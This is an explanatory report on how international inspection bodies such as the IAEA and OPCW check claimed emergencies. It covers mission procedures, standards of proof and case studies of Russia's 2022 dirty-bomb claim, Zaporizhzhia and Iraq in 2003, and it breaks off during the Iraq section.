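# International Inspection Bodies as Verifiers of Claimed Emergencies

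## What international inspection bodies do and how a mission works

International inspection bodies are organisations or missions that states send to check facts on the ground and report back. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) polices the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The United Nations assembles teams to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks and human-rights abuses, and the World Health Organization (WHO) checks reports of outbreaks. Much of this work is routine. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

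Governments sometimes claim an emergency, such as that an enemy has used nerve agent or is about to finish a nuclear bomb. These claims are hard to check because the government making them usually holds the evidence, often as intelligence it will not share. It also benefits from being believed, since an emergency can justify a strike, sanctions or special powers at home, and it wants action before anyone can investigate. A government under real attack would behave in much the same way, so outsiders can learn little from this behaviour about whether the claim is true.

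The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, 2026) warned that the mere allegation of a biological attack could inflame a conflict. The accused state's denial doesn't settle the matter, because the state and its allies have reasons to lie. An inspector who works for neither side is therefore appealing. Among the arms-control treaties they examined, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that two-party treaties nearly always had the parties inspect each other, while treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often. One reason they give is that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. This explains the states' choice but doesn't show whether the inspections worked.

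*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that some scholars and public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have suggested the IAEA as a model for artificial intelligence. Whether a similar body could check a claimed AI emergency depends a good deal on what existing inspection bodies can do.

### The bodies and their powers

States built these bodies one treaty or one crisis at a time, and their powers differ accordingly.

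| Body | Legal basis | Who can trigger it | Host-state consent | May it name those responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Its Statute (1957) and an agreement with each state | The agency itself, under the agreement; a state can also invite it | Comes in advance with the agreement | It reports a state's breach of its own obligations, not who carried out an attack |
| OPCW | Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997) | Any member state | Comes in advance with the treaty | Its attribution team covers Syria only |
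| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | General Assembly resolution 42/37 C (1987) | Any UN member state | Needed | No express power, but it reports clues to a weapon's origin |
| UNMOVIC (Iraq; wound up in 2007) | Security Council resolutions 1284 (1999) and 1441 (2002) | The Security Council | The Council ordered Iraq to give access | It reported on Iraq's own weapons |
| WHO | International Health Regulations (2005) | The affected state's notification, or WHO after outside reports | Needed for a visit | No |
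| UN human-rights inquiries | A separate decision for each | Usually the Human Rights Council; also the Security Council or Secretary-General | Needed to enter, not to investigate from outside | Often, though individuals' names mostly stay confidential |
| UN evidence mechanism for Syria | General Assembly resolution 71/248 (2016) | The General Assembly, which created it | Needed to enter | It prepares files on suspects for courts |

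Host-state consent means permission from the government that controls the site. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention gives much of this permission in advance. The Convention's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* gives inspectors a right of access to any area that the alleged attack could have affected, and to hospitals and refugee camps. The Secretary-General's Mechanism has no such treaty behind it. The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989) presents all of the Mechanism's expert-drafted procedures as recommendations and leaves acceptance to the states affected. The difference is smaller in practice, because inspectors do not force entry and, even with a legal right of access, depend on the soldiers at the checkpoint to let them through.

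The bodies are also organised differently. The IAEA and OPCW have permanent inspectors, while the Mechanism relies on a roster of experts and laboratories. Member states nominate them and UNODA, the UN disarmament office, keeps the roster, according to its *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. The Mechanism is the only international route for investigating an alleged biological attack, since the treaty against biological weapons has no inspectorate. The OPCW now handles alleged chemical attacks, except where a country outside the Convention is involved. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations* records three countries in which the Mechanism has been used under its current guidelines: Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992, and Syria in 2013.

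A state can also use these bodies to show that an accusation against it is false. A clause of the IAEA Statute, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), allows the agency to apply safeguards, its system of declarations, inspections and measurements, to any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that accuses another member can request a challenge inspection. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from an Indian defence institute, gives the notice period as at least 12 hours and notes that three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can vote to stop a frivolous request. No challenge inspection had taken place by 2014, according to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*.

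### From allegation to report

Suppose a government reports that enemy aircraft dropped nerve agent on one of its border towns on Tuesday morning, and asks for an investigation. (Chemical attacks make a good example because their written procedures are unusually full.)

Under the 1989 guidelines, a government requesting an investigation should give the location, the weather, the type of weapon, the number of dead and injured, their symptoms and any samples already collected. The Secretary-General then judges whether the information is sufficient and credible, and can ask the government further questions. The Secretary-General aims to decide within 24 hours of receiving the report and to have a team on its way within another 48, and must give the government an explanation if the request is declined. The OPCW's Director-General works to a similar timetable and must explain the delay if no team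 has left within 24 hours of the request.

The mission then needs a mandate, the written authority that sets what it may investigate, where, and whether it may name those responsible. For our border town, existing rules supply most of the mandate. For a human-rights inquiry, diplomats write a new one each time, and their wording can bias the result before the mission begins. The 2015 handbook on commissions of inquiry from the United Nations human-rights office gives examples. In 2006 the Human Rights Council asked a commission to investigate Israel's actions in Lebanon. The commissioners concluded that they could not also examine Hezbollah's actions in Israel without usurping the Council's powers. Deadlines matter too. A 2011 commission on Côte d'Ivoire had roughly six weeks to investigate and write its report.

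The next step is to negotiate access, including who protects the convoy, how equipment and samples pass through customs unopened, and where the team can work safely. Under the 1989 guidelines, the host government should preserve the site and locate the casualties. It may also send an observer, but its officials should not press the experts for political statements. If the team cannot reach the town, it may instead go to a neighbouring country where survivors have fled.

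On arrival, the team confirms that it is in the right place and records the coordinates. It collects soil, water, vegetation and munition fragments, along with blood and urine from patients, and takes control samples from clean ground nearby. Doctors examine casualties and read hospital records. Interviewers use a questionnaire covering events from before the attack to its after-effects, and they let witnesses describe what they saw, heard or felt without leading them. They ask about details such as the colour of the cloud, the order of the noises and how long each symptom took to appear. It is hard to coach witnesses on such details because their answers have to fit the weather, the chemistry and what other witnesses remember.

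The samples need a chain of custody, a documented record of who held each one from collection to analysis, so that any tampering would show. The guidelines give the most weight to samples that team members collected themselves and kept in their custody throughout. A soil sample that a warring party hands over may be genuine, but the team has only that party's word for where it came from.

The experts prepare three sets of samples, label them with a code and seal them. They include clean controls that the laboratories cannot tell apart from the other samples. Two laboratories start work immediately, and a third joins if their results conflict or are inconclusive. The OPCW has also divided samples into eight portions. One goes to the inspected state, which lets its government run the test itself if it suspects a fabricated result. Two are for tests on site, and five are for outside laboratories.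 If a sample is sent off site, at least two of those laboratories must analyse it.

The OPCW (2026) requires laboratories to be accredited and to have taken part in at least three of the last five OPCW proficiency tests, and it looks for a run of successful results. The OPCW (2024) listed 26 laboratories in 21 countries as qualified for environmental samples in February 2024, and 19 in 14 countries for biomedical ones. The network had never received a sample from a real case until 2013. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the organisation does not reveal which laboratory handles which job. This shields the chemists from pressure, but everyone else has to take the selection on trust.

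### Weighing the evidence

The team must decide how sure it has to be before it states something as fact. International inquiries require less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts demand. Most use "reasonable grounds to believe" or a similar standard, which is met when a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe the thing happened. Some use the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

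The labels for standards of proof are less precise than they sound. The United Nations handbook lists a 2010 inquiry into Israel's interception of an aid flotilla as using the balance of probabilities, yet the inquiry's members wrote that the evidence had to leave them feeling "sure of their conclusions", which is similar to what an English judge would tell a jury in a murder trial. How investigators treat each piece of evidence probably matters more than the label. The handbook recommends seeking corroboration from two other independent and reliable sources, but accepts that one may have to be enough and that a torture victim may have no other witness.

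Missions use the lower standard of reasonable grounds because inspectors cannot compel testimony or search a defence ministry. Critics who object that a mission has not proved its case beyond reasonable doubt are usually right, but the objection is usually irrelevant because the mission was not trying to meet that standard. The standard of proof in an inquiry's terms of reference cannot settle whether reasonable grounds are enough to justify starting a bombing campaign.

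Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and a final one within 30 days. Both go to the Executive Council and all member states. Under the 1989 guidelines, the team should state how far it has substantiated the alleged events, and may estimate their probability. Any expert who disagrees with the majority can record a dissent in the report.

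### What happened, and who did it

Fact-finding establishes whether an event took place and what it was. Attribution names the state, unit or person responsible. In Syria the OPCW gave these jobs to separate teams. Its Fact-Finding Mission determines whether chemical weapons were used. Its Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019, tries to identify the perpetrators of incidents where the Mission found that they were used or probably used.

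Confirming that a chemical weapon was used and identifying who used it require different evidence. Sarin in a soil sample shows that the chemical was present, but to learn who dropped it, investigators need flight records, the history of the munition and some idea of who commanded the airfield. The two jobs still overlap. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires an ordinary investigation to report anything that might reveal a weapon's origin, including impurities found by a laboratory. And if only one side in a war has aircraft, a report that the chemical fell from an aircraft effectively identifies the side responsible.

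Naming individuals is even more sensitive. Of the commissions that the United Nations handbook covers, only those on Timor-Leste (2006) and Guinea (2009) published perpetrators' names. The others listed the names confidentially for senior UN officials. The commission on Darfur said it withheld names because suspects had a right to due process, it had no power to prosecute, and witnesses might face reprisals.

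Attribution also does not establish legal guilt. In the third report of its attribution team, the OPCW (2023) stressed that the team is not a judicial body and can neither assign individual criminal responsibility nor make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. The team links conduct to a person or a government. The evidence mechanism for Syria can then use the material to build files for prosecutors, and a court may eventually rule on the cases.

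### When inspectors find nothing

When inspectors report that they "found no indication" of an event, they are describing the result of their search. Concluding that the event did not happen also requires the premise that the search would probably have found signs of it if it had.

A simple calculation shows how much this premise matters. Suppose outsiders think an accusation is as likely to be true as false, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. If inspectors would detect a real case nine times in ten and they find nothing, the chance that the accusation is true drops from 50% to about 9%. If they would detect it two times in ten, the chance drops only to about 44%.

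How easily a mission can test a claim depends on how specific the claim is. Inspectors who have access can easily check whether a bomb is in a named building tonight, but a claim that a weapons programme exists somewhere in a large country may be close to untestable. Chemical analysis can show whether a particular chemical is present in a sample, but a negative result applies only to that sample, and the OPCW acknowledged that its reference database might not contain the compound in question. Its chemists also worry about false positives, which they noted would have far-reaching political consequences. If too much time has passed for an objective inquiry, the Secretary-General may decide not to send a team, and that decision is not evidence for or against the claim.

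UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that under a comprehensive safeguards agreement the IAEA verifies both that a state's declared nuclear material is as described (correctness) and that nothing is missing from the declaration (completeness). Completeness is much harder to verify. The agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors short-notice access to more places. A finding of "no indication" is therefore stronger evidence in countries with an Additional Protocol.

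### Who decides what follows

Inspectors report breaches to states, which are responsible for acting on them. At the IAEA, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 governments that makes the formal finding. Under the Statute, as Fisher (2023) describes it, the Board should call on the state to remedy the breach and must also report the case, in practice to the UN Security Council.

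The Security Council's members decide how to respond to such a report. After the Board reported Iran in February 2006, the Council adopted six resolutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The Board reported Iran again on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That vote did not impose new sanctions or authorise military action, as NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, pointed out. The OPCW's members can suspend a state's privileges within the organisation, but Wasil notes that they too depend largely on the Security Council and individual governments for anything harsher.

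This division of labour is useful because inspectors who could order sanctions would find it harder to gain access, and their chemical analysis would look more political. But it also means that a careful finding can lead to no action. These bodies' rules don't require governments to wait for the report, so a government that has already decided to strike can do so while the samples are still in transit.

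## Ukraine, 2022: the nuclear agency checks Russia's dirty-bomb claim

In late October 2022, Russia accused Ukraine of preparing to set off a dirty bomb. Within eleven days, IAEA inspectors had visited three sites and found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. The check was quick mainly because Russia had named the sites and Ukraine wanted the inspectors to come.

A dirty bomb uses conventional explosives to scatter radioactive material, as the German broadcaster DW explains in *Fact check* (2022). It causes no nuclear explosion. The material could be uranium or plutonium from the nuclear industry, but it could equally be caesium or cobalt from hospital or factory equipment, which limits what nuclear inspectors can rule out. Goldenberg and Potter (2022), in *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions*, write that the United States, the Soviet Union,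 Britain and Iraq all worked on radiological weapons and abandoned them, usually because of a mix of technical problems, cost and doubtful military value. No country has used one in war.

### From a Telegram post to the Security Council

The dirty-bomb story began before the invasion. The earliest version Goldenberg and Potter found dates from February 4, 2022, when a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel posted screenshots that supposedly showed Ukrainian nationalists preparing a radiological weapon. A Ukrainian news agency replied that the object looked like a home-made bomb with a radiation meter thrown on top, and that the text contained mistakes a native speaker was unlikely to make.

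The details of the claim then kept changing. On February 25 a presenter on Russian state television said that the Ukrainian government was not seriously pursuing a dirty bomb but that nationalist groups might. By March 6 the Russian defence ministry was accusing Ukraine's security service of plotting with the Azov unit to blow up a reactor in Kharkiv. The facility was a research assembly that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. On the same day three Russian news agencies ran nearly identical stories citing the same unnamed official. *Russian War Report* (2022), by the disinformation-tracking group DFRLab, documented that in May another Telegram channel misrepresented remarks by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, to support the claim.

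This history gave outsiders good reason to consider the October version unlikely at the outset. It doesn't prove that version false, since a government can discover a real plot after months of promoting imaginary ones. By March, Russia had barely raised the matter abroad, which Goldenberg and Potter took as a sign that the intended audience was domestic.

By October 23, Ukrainian advances were threatening to trap about 25,000 Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro river, according to *Six Days in October*, a chronology from the Washington think tank CSIS. That day, Russian state media reported that Ukraine had almost finished a dirty bomb, which it would use to accuse Russia of a nuclear attack. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts with the same warning. The American, British and French foreign ministers jointly called the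 allegation "transparently false" and said the world would see through any attempt to use it "as a pretext for escalation", according to DW's *Ukraine updates* (2022). DW also reported President Zelenskyy's view that Russia was planning such an attack itself and would blame Ukraine.

On October 24 Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzya, wrote to the Secretary-General. His letter, quoted in the state agency TASS's *Russia urging UN chief to prevent Kiev’s `dirty bomb’ provocation*, asked him to do everything in his power to stop the plan and warned that Russia would treat it as "an act of nuclear terrorism". The Security Council discussed the accusation behind closed doors the next day. Britain's deputy ambassador said afterwards that he had seen no new evidence. His Russian counterpart, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the evidence was intelligence, which Russia had shared with Western counterparts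 who had the necessary clearance. The Nation's *Russia raises accusation at UN of Ukraine ‘dirty bomb’ plans* (2022) reports that he was satisfied with having raised awareness and did not mind if people said Russia was crying wolf should nothing happen. The absence of an attack could hardly refute such a warning, because Russia could say that the publicity had prevented it.

Western leaders did not know what Russia was trying to achieve, as President Biden admitted on October 25. CSIS lists five possible motives: preparing a pretext for nuclear use, making a veiled threat, acting on a sincere fear of a Ukrainian plot, rallying the Russian public, and distracting attention from other activity. It finds that the pretext and sincere-fear explanations both fit much of the available evidence. An inspection could help establish whether Ukraine was building a dirty bomb, but it couldn't show whether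 Russia believed its accusation.

### The inspection

Ukraine sent the IAEA written requests for inspectors. By October 24 the agency was preparing to visit two sites. Both were already under safeguards, and agency inspectors had visited one a month earlier, so they had recent records to compare with their new findings.

In Moscow on October 27, Vladimir Putin urged the agency to inspect Ukraine's nuclear facilities and said that Russia favoured the planned visits, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity*. But on the same day, Nebenzya warned Grossi that Ukraine might be building the bomb at sites that were not on the inspectors' list. Russia was therefore preparing an objection to the inspectors' findings before they had set out, even as it supported their visits.

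The visits began on Monday, October 31, and were over by Thursday. The New Daily's *UN officials find no sign of Ukraine ‘dirty bomb’* (2022) noted that the inspectors visited three sites instead of two, and that Russia had mentioned all three. The sites were Kyiv's Institute for Nuclear Research, a mining and processing plant in the town of Zhovti Vody, and Dnipro's Pivdennyi Machine-Building Plant, a rocket maker better known by its Russian name, Yuzhmash.

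On November 3, the IAEA (2022) wrote that the inspectors had enjoyed "unfettered access" and completed all their planned work. Based on the results so far and information from Ukraine, they had found no indications of undeclared nuclear activities or materials at the three locations. They had also taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of past work with nuclear material, but the agency's laboratories had yet to analyze them.

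On November 17 the Board of Governors, without waiting for the laboratory results, adopted a resolution that welcomed Grossi's assessment and described the visits as "complementary accesses", meaning access to places beyond the usual inspection points. The vote was 24 in favour, with Russia and China against and seven states abstaining, among them India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine*. In the same resolution the Board told Russia to withdraw its personnel from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and give up its claim to own it, so a government could accept everything the inspectors had reported and still abstain.

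The sample results reached the Board in Grossi's next report, which an IAEA timeline (2023) dates to February 22, 2023, nearly four months after the visits. According to Britain's statement to the March meeting, *IAEA Board of Governors* (Kitsell, 2023), the final analysis had found no indications of undeclared nuclear activities, or of materials related to dirty bombs or "high explosive compounds". Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, had expected the results by early January. Even then, they would have come far too late to influence decisions in October about how to respond.

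### How much the finding showed

Ulyanov made the best case against the inspection in an interview with Sputnik, a Russian state agency (relayed in Shabbir, 2022, *IAEA Results Of Samples' Examination Taken In Ukraine*). He argued that Ukraine had hundreds if not thousands of facilities with radioactive material, that the inspectors had spent at most eight hours at each site, and that the IAEA deals with uranium, plutonium and thorium, not caesium, cobalt or strontium.

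He had a point about the materials. Safeguards are not designed to find a hospital's caesium source, because it can't be used to make a nuclear weapon. A team could confirm every gram of a site's declared uranium and still miss a stolen caesium source in a garage across the road. The later findings went somewhat further than the November 3 statement, because they referred explicitly to dirty bombs and, in Kitsell's account, to explosives. But neither the statement nor the later findings make clear how thoroughly anyone looked for medical or industrial sources.

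The inspectors also could not determine whether Ukraine was planning an attack, as Russia claimed, because a plan can exist before anyone has moved any material. Their clean result in early November did not rule out later preparations, although Grossi offered to send inspectors back.

Some of the coverage went beyond the evidence. Axios' *UN nuclear inspection finds no evidence for Russia's "dirty bomb" claim* said the inspections "appeared to refute" the allegation, which is defensible. By February, The National (2023) had reported that the agency said it had debunked the claim. "Debunked" fairly describes the result for the accusation about the three sites, but it is too strong for the whole of Ukraine.

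Even so, the result considerably weakened Russia's case, because Russia had made specific claims. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov spoke of "concrete information" about Ukrainian institutes with the technology to make a dirty bomb, and Russia alleged that Kyiv had ordered two organisations to build one. Outsiders had not seen the underlying intelligence and could test only its claims about the named sites. When inspectors found no evidence of such work there, outsiders had less reason to trust the same source about other sites.

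Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider starts at even odds that Ukraine is building a dirty bomb, and thinks that if it is, there's an 80% chance that the work is at the sites Russia named. Inspectors at the right site would have an 80% chance of noticing the work, and would never raise a false alarm. A clean result then cuts the probability of a bomb program from 50% to about 26%. If the outsider thinks there's only a 30% chance that Russia named the right sites, the same result cuts it only to about 43%. But someone who trusted Russia's intelligence that little had no good reason to start at even odds. The inspection was therefore the strongest evidence against the accusation for the people who had taken Russia's information most seriously.

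It also helped that Russia had in effect chosen the sites, even though Ukraine invited the inspectors. An accused government that invites inspectors can normally steer them towards places where it has nothing to hide.

### Russia's response

Russia did not accept the finding. It said Ukraine had erased the evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *IAEA inspectors find no trace of Ukrainian ‘dirty bomb’*. Ulyanov called the visits superficial and said nobody should have expected to find dirty bombs in plain sight. The Russian ambassador in Washington was still pressing the accusation on November 8, according to a summary of Bunn (2022) in *Russia’s “dirty bomb” disinformation, annotated*.

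The complaint about erased evidence was reasonable on November 3. Environmental sampling exists partly to answer it, because it is difficult to scrub a workshop so well that ultrasensitive analysis finds no trace of uranium or plutonium. Ulyanov himself called the samples the agency's most important tool and said that only their results would allow a "more or less confident answer" about the three sites. The results came back clean. According to Kitsell, who was not a neutral witness, the Russian ambassador tried to revive the accusation at the March 2023 Board meeting where the results were discussed.

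The dates don't support crediting the inspectors with ending the scare. CSIS places the last explicit Russian warning of an imminent attack on October 28, three days before the inspections began. The prospect of inspection may have discouraged further warnings, but there are other possible explanations. American officials later said that pressure from India and China had helped deter Putin from using nuclear weapons, and the Russian retreat across the Dnipro, which had been at risk when the warnings started, ended successfully on November 9. The inspections don't explain Western disbelief either, since Washington, London and Paris had rejected the claim before anyone visited a site. The inspectors' report was more useful to governments that didn't want to take either side's word.

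### The accusation about biological laboratories

Russia was also accusing Ukraine and the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine, an accusation that had appeared in the Russian press by March 2022. Some of the early evidence was poor. Goldenberg and Potter describe a picture of an old laptop, apparently held together with duct tape, which a separatist leader in Donetsk said contained NATO war plans.

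Nobody could check this accusation the way the IAEA checked the nuclear sites, because there is no inspectorate for biological weapons. The Secretary-General's Mechanism covers the alleged use of a weapon, not suspected preparations in a laboratory. Accusations of chemical attacks in the same war could at least go to the OPCW. Biological inspectors would also have had a harder job than the IAEA's, because they would have had no equivalent of its accounts of nuclear material to check against, and because a laboratory studying anthrax to protect cattle may hold the same organism as one developing a weapon.

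The biological treaty allows a state that suspects another of breaking it to complain to the Security Council, as Russia did. Russia's draft resolution proposed an investigation by a commission of all 15 Council members. The commission would have included Russia itself, the United States, which Russia was accusing, and 13 other governments with interests of their own. The resolution needed nine votes and no veto to pass. On November 2, the day before the IAEA published its finding, only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

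Outsiders learned almost nothing about the laboratories from the vote to reject the commission. Western governments had called the accusation propaganda, and they were probably right, but the vote supported that view less strongly than an inspection would have. The vote also allowed Russia to complain that the accused had blocked the inquiry. After the nuclear agency's visits, by contrast, Russia had to explain away a specific result.

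### Zaporizhzhia and the agency's neutrality in 2026

Four years later, the agency refuses to say who is responsible for attacks around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Russia and Ukraine blame each other. Russian forces have occupied the plant, which is near the front line, since March 2022. Its six reactors are shut down but still need outside electricity for cooling. On November 8, 2026, the plant lost all outside power for the 27th time in the war, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026).

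The IAEA reports strikes on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant without naming the attacker. Grossi told a press conference on November 18 that his staff were observers, not political analysts, and had to be able to independently verify whatever they said. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Гросси объяснил отказ МАГАТЭ называть ответственных за удары по Запорожской АЭС* (2026) also carried Ulyanov's complaint that Grossi would not hold Ukraine responsible. In September, RIA Novosti's *Ульянов объяснил, почему Гросси не обвиняет Украину в ударах по ЗАЭС* (2026) had reported Ulyanov's explanation that Grossi did not want to spoil his relations with Kyiv and the West.

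Grossi's reason is plausible. Staff at a power plant can photograph a damaged roof, but neither army is likely to hand over the records that would show who launched the drone. The agency has also reported things that embarrassed Russia when agency staff could see them directly. In 2023 it asked Russia to remove military vehicles from two of the plant's turbine halls, while the Russian ambassador, according to Kitsell, denied they were there. Governments can assign blame without meeting the agency's standard. In a 2022 resolution, the Board told Russia to stop its actions against Ukraine's nuclear facilities, and Kitsell told the Board that Russia alone was responsible for attacks on them.

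On November 16, 2026, Grossi proposed Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, as one of the agency's deputy directors general. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov in 2023 over what it called his part in legitimising the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and the regulator has since issued Russian operating licences for three of the plant's reactors. *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026) reports that on November 24 Ukraine demanded a reversal, that the European Union expressed regret, and that Russia expects Ferapontov to take up the post in early 2027.

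Grossi replied that he was appointing a person and not a country, and some facts support him. The previous holder was also Russian, until the agency suspended him in September over an unrelated ethics case, and the same note to the Board proposed an American for another deputy post. Ferapontov will run the Department of Nuclear Energy, while a separate department handles safeguards inspections. But Grossi is also campaigning to become UN Secretary-General, a job for which Russia can veto any candidate, and Ukraine's foreign minister brought up the campaign when he objected to the appointment. No evidence has emerged that Grossi traded the post for Russian support. The suspicion could still hurt the agency, because the quick visits of 2022 began with a written request from Kyiv, and a Ukrainian government that distrusts the agency's leadership may be slower to send another.

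## Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025: inspectors' findings and decisions for war

The United States and Britain had already rejected the accusation that inspectors went to Ukraine to test, but in 2003 they were the accusers. They said that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had kept chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme. Inspectors searched Iraq for sixteen weeks and found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. They asked for several more months, but the United States and Britain invaded on March 20.

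### The inspectors return to Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. They supervised the destruction of much of the arsenal while Iraqi officials lied to them, hid documents and sometimes refused them entry to sites. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and did not return for four years.

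Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, and it was partly right. In March 1999 Barton Gellman of The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote-monitoring system and used it to listen to the Iraqi military for nearly three years, without the commission's knowledge. The operation gave Iraq a defensible reason to refuse access, and gave governments that wanted to lift the sanctions a reason to doubt UNSCOM's reports.

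The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. The new commission's inspectors worked for the United Nations instead of being on loan from their governments. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. Iraq remained suspicious, though, and in 2003 it was still trying to attach conditions to flights by American U-2 surveillance aircraft.

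All 15 members of the Security Council voted for resolution 1441 on November 8, 2002. They declared Iraq already in breach of its obligations and offered it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a full account of its weapons programmes. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, including the presidential palaces, and could interview anyone in private, inside Iraq or abroad. False statements combined with a failure to cooperate would count as a further breach, and the Council would then meet to consider the situation. The members warned of "serious consequences" but did not make clear whether a government could start a war without a second vote.

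Between November 27 and March 17, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, nearly nine a day in total. Inspectors usually got into buildings promptly. According to the United Nations (2003) summary of the Council's March 7 meeting, UNMOVIC had seen no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance where its teams were going. Interviewing witnesses was harder. Blix (2003) told the Council in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that UNMOVIC had by then asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews and ten had accepted on its terms, seven of them in the previous week. He doubted that anyone could speak freely inside Iraq and planned to ask for interviews abroad.

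### The Niger documents and the aluminium tubes

In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam had recently sought uranium from Africa. One source of the story was a set of papers that appeared to show Niger selling uranium to Iraq. Copies had reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, according to a 2004 report by the US Senate's intelligence committee, but the IAEA did not receive them until February 4, 2003.

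The agency's analysts asked Iraq to explain its dealings with Niger and compared the format, contents and signatures of the papers with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. Seymour Hersh reported in The New Yorker that one letter, dated October 2000, bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The agency concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the documents were not authentic. On March 7 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this to the Security Council and said that the specific allegations were unfounded.

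ElBaradei had disproved the sale described in those papers, but he had not proved that Iraq never sought uranium. Britain said it had other intelligence, and an official British review led by Robin Butler judged its claim well founded in 2004. Nobody had given ElBaradei that other intelligence to test, so he could report only that the agency had no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country for weapons, found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

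Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across. The CIA believed they were parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. Iraq said it wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. However, it had specified tighter tolerances (the permitted variation in a part's dimensions) than a cheap rocket seemed to need.

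If the tubes were for rockets, as Iraq said, there should have been a real rocket programme with a paper trail, and its engineers should have had a reason to tighten the specifications. Iraq handed over design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, which the inspectors compared with what Iraqi staff told them in interviews. They were able to put together a coherent history of the purchases that explained the changing tolerances. They also examined whether the tubes could have been meant for centrifuges. Iraq would have had to redesign them considerably, and ElBaradei thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed this. He concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, a more cautious verdict than the one on the Niger papers.

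The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, disagreed. He told the same meeting that a European country where Iraq had shopped for tubes had evidence that unguided rockets did not need such tight tolerances. ElBaradei promised to keep investigating, but said that after three months of inspections his team had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

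The IAEA could be firm in its 2003 findings on Iraq's nuclear programme for several reasons. It had known the programme's people and buildings since 1991. Enriching uranium takes specialised plant and usually leaves traces, and the agency was collecting air samples every week. Iraq's industry had also decayed since the 1980s, as foreign suppliers and skilled staff left. To have a nuclear programme, Iraq would have had to rebuild much of this without anyone noticing.

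### What UNMOVIC could not settle

Blix's report on the same day was much less clear-cut. Intelligence agencies had told him that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. When his inspectors looked for these trucks, they found mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. (The main source of the story, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, admitted in 2011 that he had invented it.) Inspectors found no underground factories at the places they checked with ground-penetrating radar.

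Inspectors found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile violated the 150-kilometre range limit. By March 7, UNMOVIC had supervised the destruction of 34 of these missiles, and Blix told the Council that this was significant disarmament.

The main difficulty was the weapons that UNMOVIC called "unaccounted for" because of gaps in Iraq's records. For example, an Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran. Iraq had declared that it used about 19,500, which left 6,500 bombs that would have held roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq might have hidden or destroyed them, or its records might have been wrong. Blix warned the Council in February not to jump to the conclusion that such weapons existed, but said he could not exclude it.

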